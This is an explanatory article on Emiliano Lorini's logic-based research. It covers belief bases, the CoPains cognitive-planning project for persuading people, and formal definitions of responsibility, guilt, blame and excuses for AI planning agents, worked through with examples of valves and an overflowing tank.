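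Contradictions are another difficulty. Suppose the tourist arrives, finds the museum open and adds ¬*q* to her base. No state makes all three sentences true, so she considers nothing possible and implicitly believes everything. De Lima and colleagues allow such bases, but also describe a remedy that Lorini and Schwarzentruber published in 2021. The agent finds all the largest consistent sets of its beliefs that include the new sentence, and keeps only the beliefs that appear in every set. For the tourist, one set contains ¬*q* and *p*, and the other contains ¬*q* and the rule. They share only ¬*q*, so she gives up both old beliefs. This is very cautious, but it lets an agent revise a belief it was sure of, which was not possible in the 2007 model of surprise.

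### Planning to persuade

If beliefs are sentences in a set, persuading somebody means adding or removing sentences. De Lima and colleagues illustrate this with a boy called Bob, whose mother wants him to tidy his room. Bob believes that tidying is tiring, that being tired is bad, that crêpes are good and that losing television is bad. In this framework, Bob wants something if his set includes the belief that it leads to something good, and wants to avoid it if his set includes the belief that it leads to something bad. At the start he prefers not to tidy.

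His mother can threaten to take away television if he doesn't tidy, promise crêpes if he does, or tell him that tidying won't necessarily tire him. Any one of these alone just cancels his preference for not tidying. After the threat, for example, both options look bad to him. Any two of them, in either order, make him prefer to tidy.

The example also exposes a weakness in the framework, which doesn't represent how strong Bob's reasons are, so one promised crêpe exactly offsets any amount of tiredness. The framework also treats Bob's desires as a kind of belief. Followers of David Hume hold that no belief amounts to a desire, and de Lima and colleagues explicitly take the opposite view.

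They also tested whether a computer could handle such models. Their program checked a version in which each child would rather have help with the tidying than do it alone. With 60 children there are 2¹⁰⁸⁰ states, but the program took 5.67 seconds on a laptop because it never lists them. This is good evidence that belief bases solve the problem of size in cases like this one, where every base has only four sentences. The checking problem is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case. The program also didn't cover operations that change beliefs, so the test left out persuasion.

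Persuasion had been Lorini's practical aim for some years. He coordinated CoPains, a project to build an artificial agent that infers what a person believes and feels and then influences what they believe or do. In *Cognitive Planning in Persuasive Multimodal Communication*, Lorini lists nutrition and help for elderly people as the intended uses. The ANR gave €544,680 to the project, and the project's partners included the company DAVI and three other research laboratories.

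The method is called cognitive planning. A cognitive planner looks for a series of things to say that will change a person's mind, whereas an ordinary planner looks for a series of actions that will change the world in some desired way, such as moving a box. Lorini published the basic framework at the AAAI conference in 2021 with Jorge Fernandez Davila, Dominique Longin and Frédéric Maris. *Cognitive Planning for Persuasion* (Fernandez Davila, 2021) presents a system in which an agent first interacts with the user to learn their preferences. The agent then works out an abstract plan from actions such as informing and asking, and an interface translates the plan into ordinary language.

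Logic controls only part of the agent's behaviour. Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret (2024) base what the agent says on established psychological theories of persuasion. They found no comparable theory for gestures and facial expressions, so they use machine learning on recorded examples for these.

Sources give different dates for CoPains. The ANR's page says it started in December 2018 and was to last 36 months, whereas Lorini (2019), in *ANR project CoPains*, gives 1 February 2019 as the official start. His 2023 CV lists it as 2019 to 2023, and IRIT's *team Contracts* lists it as 2018 to 2024. The project clearly lasted longer than the planned three years. The earlier start date is probably the date of the grant, and the later one the date when work began.

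### Adding learning

A planner of this kind relies on concepts people wrote by hand, and it doesn't improve with experience. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, but it can't reason about what others believe. The EpiRL project aims to combine the two approaches, according to Baelde's *Epistemic Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers plan to test their algorithms with DAVI, in particular on a chatbot that corrects false claims about the environment.

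The ANR's page lists EpiRL as running for 48 months from February 2023, to early 2027, which matches IRIT's dates. Lorini's CV lists 2025 as the end date, which looks like a mistake. The CV also names Schwarzentruber, then in Rennes, as principal investigator, while the ANR now lists David Baelde of the École normale supérieure de Rennes. Schwarzentruber had an address at the École normale supérieure de Lyon by 2024, so Baelde may have taken over when Schwarzentruber moved. Lorini and Schwarzentruber have kept working on the subject together, and wrote *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with three co-authors.

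## How did he come to write about responsibility and ethical AI?

Lorini came to write about responsibility through his work on regret. To define regret in 2009, he and Schwarzentruber needed a formula to express that an agent could have prevented something, and people rely on the same idea when they hold each other responsible. According to the CSAuthors entry *Emiliano Lorini*, he published on the logical foundations of moral agency in 2012 and on moral guilt in 2013. In 2014 he published the article *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* with Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor. His later papers on planning take their main definitions from that article.

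### Two kinds of responsibility, and guilt

The 2014 article uses STIT, the logic of what an agent's choices guarantee. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, build on the 2014 article's division of responsibility into causal and agentive parts. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if its actions contributed to the outcome in some way. It is also agentively responsible if it knew that its actions would contribute or, in some cases, that they might.

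Causal responsibility can be active or passive. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its choice guaranteed the outcome whatever anybody else did. The outcome must also have been avoidable, so nobody is actively responsible for the sunrise. An agent is passively responsible if it let the outcome happen but could have prevented it. The definition of regret adds the agent's desire and knowledge to this condition.

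Guilt is like regret, except that the outcome is judged by a moral standard instead of by what the agent wanted. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) describes how Lorini and Roland Mühlenbernd measured guilt in a 2018 article on fairness norms. Each outcome has a moral score, called its "ideality", such as how well the worst-off person does. An agent's guilt is the difference between the highest ideality it could have brought about, given what the others did, and the ideality of what happened. Suppose Ada divides ten euros between herself and Ben and keeps eight. Ben, who is worst off, gets two euros but would have got five from an equal split, so Ada's guilt is 3. If she wants only money, her only regret is that she didn't keep all ten.

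Blame concerns what other people did. The title of a 2017 paper that Lorini co-wrote equates one kind of anger with "blaming accountable agents for unattainable desires". In this sense, a traveller who has missed a train he wanted to catch is angry with the taxi driver if he holds the driver accountable for that.

### Who answers for an influenced choice?

Lorini's main partner on legal questions is the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor. They have written papers together on paradoxes in the law, on what people ought to do after breaking a duty, and on legal reasoning from past cases. Several of their other papers concern social influence. They published a STIT logic of influence in 2014 and a journal version in 2016, and connected influence to responsibility in the paper that won the JURIX award in 2015.

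An example shows why influence needs special treatment. Ada is about to close a valve on a filling tank when her supervisor tells her, falsely, that the tank has an automatic cut-off. She leaves the valve open and the tank overflows. The test for passive responsibility holds Ada's choice fixed, so she would leave the valve open even if the supervisor told the truth, and the supervisor doesn't count as passively responsible. The supervisor doesn't count as actively responsible either, because STIT treats the choices of different agents as independent, so no lie can guarantee that Ada leaves the valve open.

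To represent influence, a logic has to let Ada's choice depend on what the supervisor does. One way is to assume that she chooses rationally, given what she believes and wants. The lie then changes which choice is rational for her, although she remains free to close the valve. Ada is still causally responsible for the overflow, because she could have prevented it. But she lacks the agentive part of responsibility because, unlike the supervisor, she didn't know that leaving the valve open might cause an overflow.

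Lorini and Sartor returned to people in the supervisor's position in *The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (2021). As Parker and colleagues describe it, the paper is about secondary responsibility, the responsibility of an agent who influences another to act. Lorini and Sartor assess this responsibility relative to a set of values. They also consider the principle that an agent without an excuse is more responsible, where what counts as an excuse depends on which values the agent controls.

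The question also applied to Lorini's own engineering. In 2021 he, Sartor and two co-authors published a logical theory of persuasion and deception, while his CoPains project was building an artificial agent to persuade people.

### Planning with values

Lorini began publishing on ethical planning in 2022 with Umberto Grandi and Timothy Parker, both at IRIT. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), the three used linear temporal logic to state an agent's values. LTLf, its version for finite histories, adds the operators "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, which can be used to define "eventually" and "always". A value can therefore concern the whole course of a plan, such as "the robot never blocks the fire exit".

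The values can have different priorities. To compare two outcomes, the agent starts with the most important group of values and, for each outcome, subtracts the number violated from the number satisfied. It considers the next group only if the outcomes tie. If the fire-exit value is the only one in the most important group, no amount of cleaning can make up for blocking the exit. Parker and colleagues leave open where the values come from and how to translate them into logic.

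The team then used responsibility to choose between plans. This involves anticipating, before the agent acts, whether a plan could make it responsible for some outcome, given everything the others might do. Attribution is instead done afterwards, based on what happened. Parker and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper on anticipation that they knew of no other work that used responsibility to select plans. They also added contributive responsibility, an idea from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. An agent has this kind of responsibility if it belongs to a group whose actions together bring about the outcome.

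In that paper, a plan is a fixed list of actions. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) moved from plans to strategies, which can respond to what happens. IJCAI published this work as *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025). Two of its four authors, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Gianmarco Parretti, are affiliated with La Sapienza in Rome.

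De Giacomo and colleagues also introduced excuses. In one version of their example, a robot must make sure that a plant gets water exactly once on a day when it may rain. The robot waters it in the morning, and it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the second watering, since it could have left the plant alone. But it has an excuse, because on a dry day that choice would have left the plant without water.

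An agent has no excuse if it could have prevented the outcome with a strategy that dominates its own. One strategy dominates another if it avoids the bad outcome in every case where the other does, and strictly dominates it if it also avoids it in at least one other case. A strategy that no other strictly dominates is called best-effort. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent risks responsibility without an excuse exactly when its strategy isn't best-effort. Since a best-effort strategy always exists, an agent can always avoid that risk, even when it can't guarantee a good outcome.

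### Two valves and an overflowing tank

Suppose that Ada and Ben could each have closed a valve, neither did, and the tank overflowed. The verdict depends on the plumbing. If both valves are on one pipe, closing either stops the water. If the tank has two pipes with a valve on each, and either pipe can fill it, somebody has to close both. With the other person's inaction held fixed, the definitions give these results for each of them:

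| Kind of responsibility | One pipe | Two pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Active | No | Yes |
| Passive | Yes | No |
| Contributive | Yes | Yes |
| Passive, without an excuse | Yes | No |

With one pipe, Ada's inaction didn't guarantee the overflow, because Ben could have closed his valve. But she could have prevented it, and she has no excuse, since closing her valve would have worked whatever Ben did.

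With two pipes, Ada's inaction alone guaranteed the overflow. But closing her valve would not have prevented it, because Ben's was open too, so she isn't passively responsible. The same is true of Ben, so a program that checked only for passive responsibility would find neither of them responsible.

This last result changes if we don't know Ben's strategy. Perhaps he would have closed his valve if Ada had closed hers, in which case she could have prevented the overflow. That strategy fits what happened just as well as never closing the valve. When only the history is known, De Giacomo and colleagues count an agent as responsible if the agent could have prevented the outcome against at least one strategy that fits the history. In their model the agent moves first at each step, so Ben can respond to Ada. She is then passively responsible with two pipes as well, and without an excuse. This is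 a low standard of proof, because an accuser only has to show that Ada might have prevented the overflow.

The two-pipe tank also shows the main benefit Parker and colleagues see in anticipation. Neither Ada nor Ben can prevent the overflow alone, but each risks responsibility by leaving a valve open and avoids it by closing the valve. If both want to avoid responsibility, they close their valves and the tank doesn't overflow, even if they can't communicate.

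Avoiding responsibility can also make agents too cautious. In the 2023 paper's example, a self-driving car approaches a junction without knowing whether a second car has already crossed. If both cars move at once, they collide. The only plan with no risk of responsibility for a collision is never to move, so two cars that aim to avoid responsibility could wait forever unless they also have a reason to cross.

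### How hard are these questions for a computer?

In the 2023 planning model, deciding whether an agent is passively responsible for an outcome is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is contributively responsible is harder. For passive responsibility, the hard part is finding a plan that would have prevented the outcome.

For strategies, De Giacomo and colleagues separate the sources of difficulty:

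| Kind of responsibility | Growth with the outcome formula | Growth with the formula for the environment | Growth with the size of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| Passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| Passive, without an excuse | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |

The environment formula describes what the rest of the world can do. The results for passive responsibility cover both anticipating it and attributing it from a history, and the time needed grows only polynomially with the history's length.

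2EXPTIME means the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential. For example, 2 to the power 2⁵ is about 4.3 billion, while 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The growth comes from translating a formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a history step by step and accepts it if the formula is true. To check for excuses, the algorithm needs a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible next state at each step and whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Finding a strategy that avoids responsibility without an excuse is also 2EXPTIME-complete, like checking one.

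These are worst cases, and a short formula may cause no trouble. But De Giacomo and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unclear how large a problem their algorithms could handle in practice. The 2023 paper outlines how to translate some of its problems into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, so existing software could solve them.

### Degrees of blame

All these definitions give a yes or a no. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead give blame a degree between 0 and 1. They compare what the agent did, *a*, with an alternative, *b*:

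Blame(*a*, *b*) = δ × (*N* − extra cost of *b*) / *N*

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was with *a* than with *b*, or zero if it was no more likely. The extra cost is zero if *b* costs no more than *a*. The number *N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest result among the alternatives.

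In the one-pipe case, suppose Ada was 90% sure that Ben would close his valve. Leaving hers open gave a 10% chance of an overflow and closing it gave none, so her degree of blame is 0.1 if closing has no cost. If she was 90% sure that he wouldn't close his, her degree of blame is 0.9, which falls to 0.72 if closing hers has a cost of 20 and *N* is 100. The yes-or-no definitions give the same result for Ada whatever she expected of Ben.

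The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about it. To judge the doctor, they would use the probabilities that a doctor who had read the warnings would have had.

Their measure does worse with two pipes. If Ada was 90% sure that Ben would leave his valve open, closing hers would have cut the chance of an overflow only from 100% to 90%, so her blame is 0.1. If Ben expected the same of her, his is also 0.1, although together they could easily have prevented the overflow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result "somewhat disconcerting" for fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. The two researchers give the fishermen a degree of blame close to 1 when treating them as a single agent, but leave the question of how to divide it among them to further research. Active responsibility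 handles this case better, since both Ada and Ben have it in full.

### Does the multi-value paper close the gap?

The 2024 paper by Parker and colleagues partly closes the gap by letting an agent weigh several values and compare better and worse kinds of responsibility, but it doesn't include probabilities.

Suppose there is one pipe, closing each valve stops a different production line, and preventing an overflow matters more than keeping the lines running. Ada now has an excuse for leaving her valve open, because if Ben had closed his, there would have been no overflow and her line would have kept running. Ben has the same excuse, so neither is responsible without an excuse. Ada would have this excuse even if Ben had never closed a valve before.

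Parker and colleagues partly solve this by asking agents to minimise their worst possible regret as well. If Ada leaves her valve open, the worst result is an overflow she could have prevented, whereas if she closes it, the worst result is a line stopped for nothing. An overflow is worse, so she should close the valve. They prove that there is always a strategy that both minimises regret and leaves the agent with an excuse for any bad outcome it could have prevented.

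In this paper, regret is a set of violated and satisfied values, not a number. A robot could therefore explain that both its options risked an overflow, but one would at least have kept a line running. Most people would find this explanation more useful than a comparison of 0.8 with 0.4.

But the rule considers only the worst case, however unlikely, so a one-in-a-million overflow would outweigh an almost certain stoppage. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that another strategy might do better "overall", and suggest that future work add information about likelihood.

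They also tried a stricter rule, under which an excuse must be at least as weighty as the accusation, but it can rank plans in a circle. For example, a cleaning robot might have three plans. Each completes three, two or no jobs depending on what a customer does, and each is best for a different customer behaviour. The stricter rule can then favour the first plan over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. So they kept the weaker rule, under which any possible advantage, however small, is an excuse.

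### What other researchers have added

*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) extended the definitions of active and passive responsibility to groups. With two pipes, Ada and Ben are passively responsible as a pair but not individually.

They also argue that passive responsibility doesn't identify who actually caused the outcome. In their example, two killers poison a drink, a waiter serves it and a guard does nothing. The guard is passively responsible because he could have stepped in, but the waiter isn't, because one of the killers would have served the drink anyway. Karimian and colleagues therefore add a test for causes, which the waiter meets and the guard doesn't, because they don't count doing nothing as an actual cause. Only the killers, as a pair, meet both tests.

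Neither Ada nor Ben is responsible for the overflow by the test for causes, whether there is one pipe or two. This seems wrong if it was their job to watch the tank. Ramírez Abarca's *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) offers a way to represent such a job. His version of STIT includes what agents know, intend and ought to do, and in it an agent deserves blame if it failed to do what it ought to have done.

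This line of research is also beginning to use probabilities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites both the IJCAI paper and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner.

### What he has said about AI

Lorini's published reasons for this work are mostly practical. In the LTLf paper, he and his co-authors argue that any ethical artificial agent should be able to reason about responsibility, so that it could make amends for damage it has caused and avoid exposing itself or others to blame and sanctions. The multi-value paper presents responsibility as a key notion in "creating safe, reliable and ethical AI".

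Lorini and his co-authors leave moral responsibility undefined in their 2023 planning paper because philosophers disagree widely about its criteria. They consider agentive responsibility necessary for it but not sufficient.

In 2018 Lorini, Olivier Boissier and Grégory Bonnet edited a special issue of the *Revue d'Intelligence Artificielle* on ethics and artificial intelligence. Neither the LTLf paper nor the multi-value paper takes a position on catastrophic AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI.
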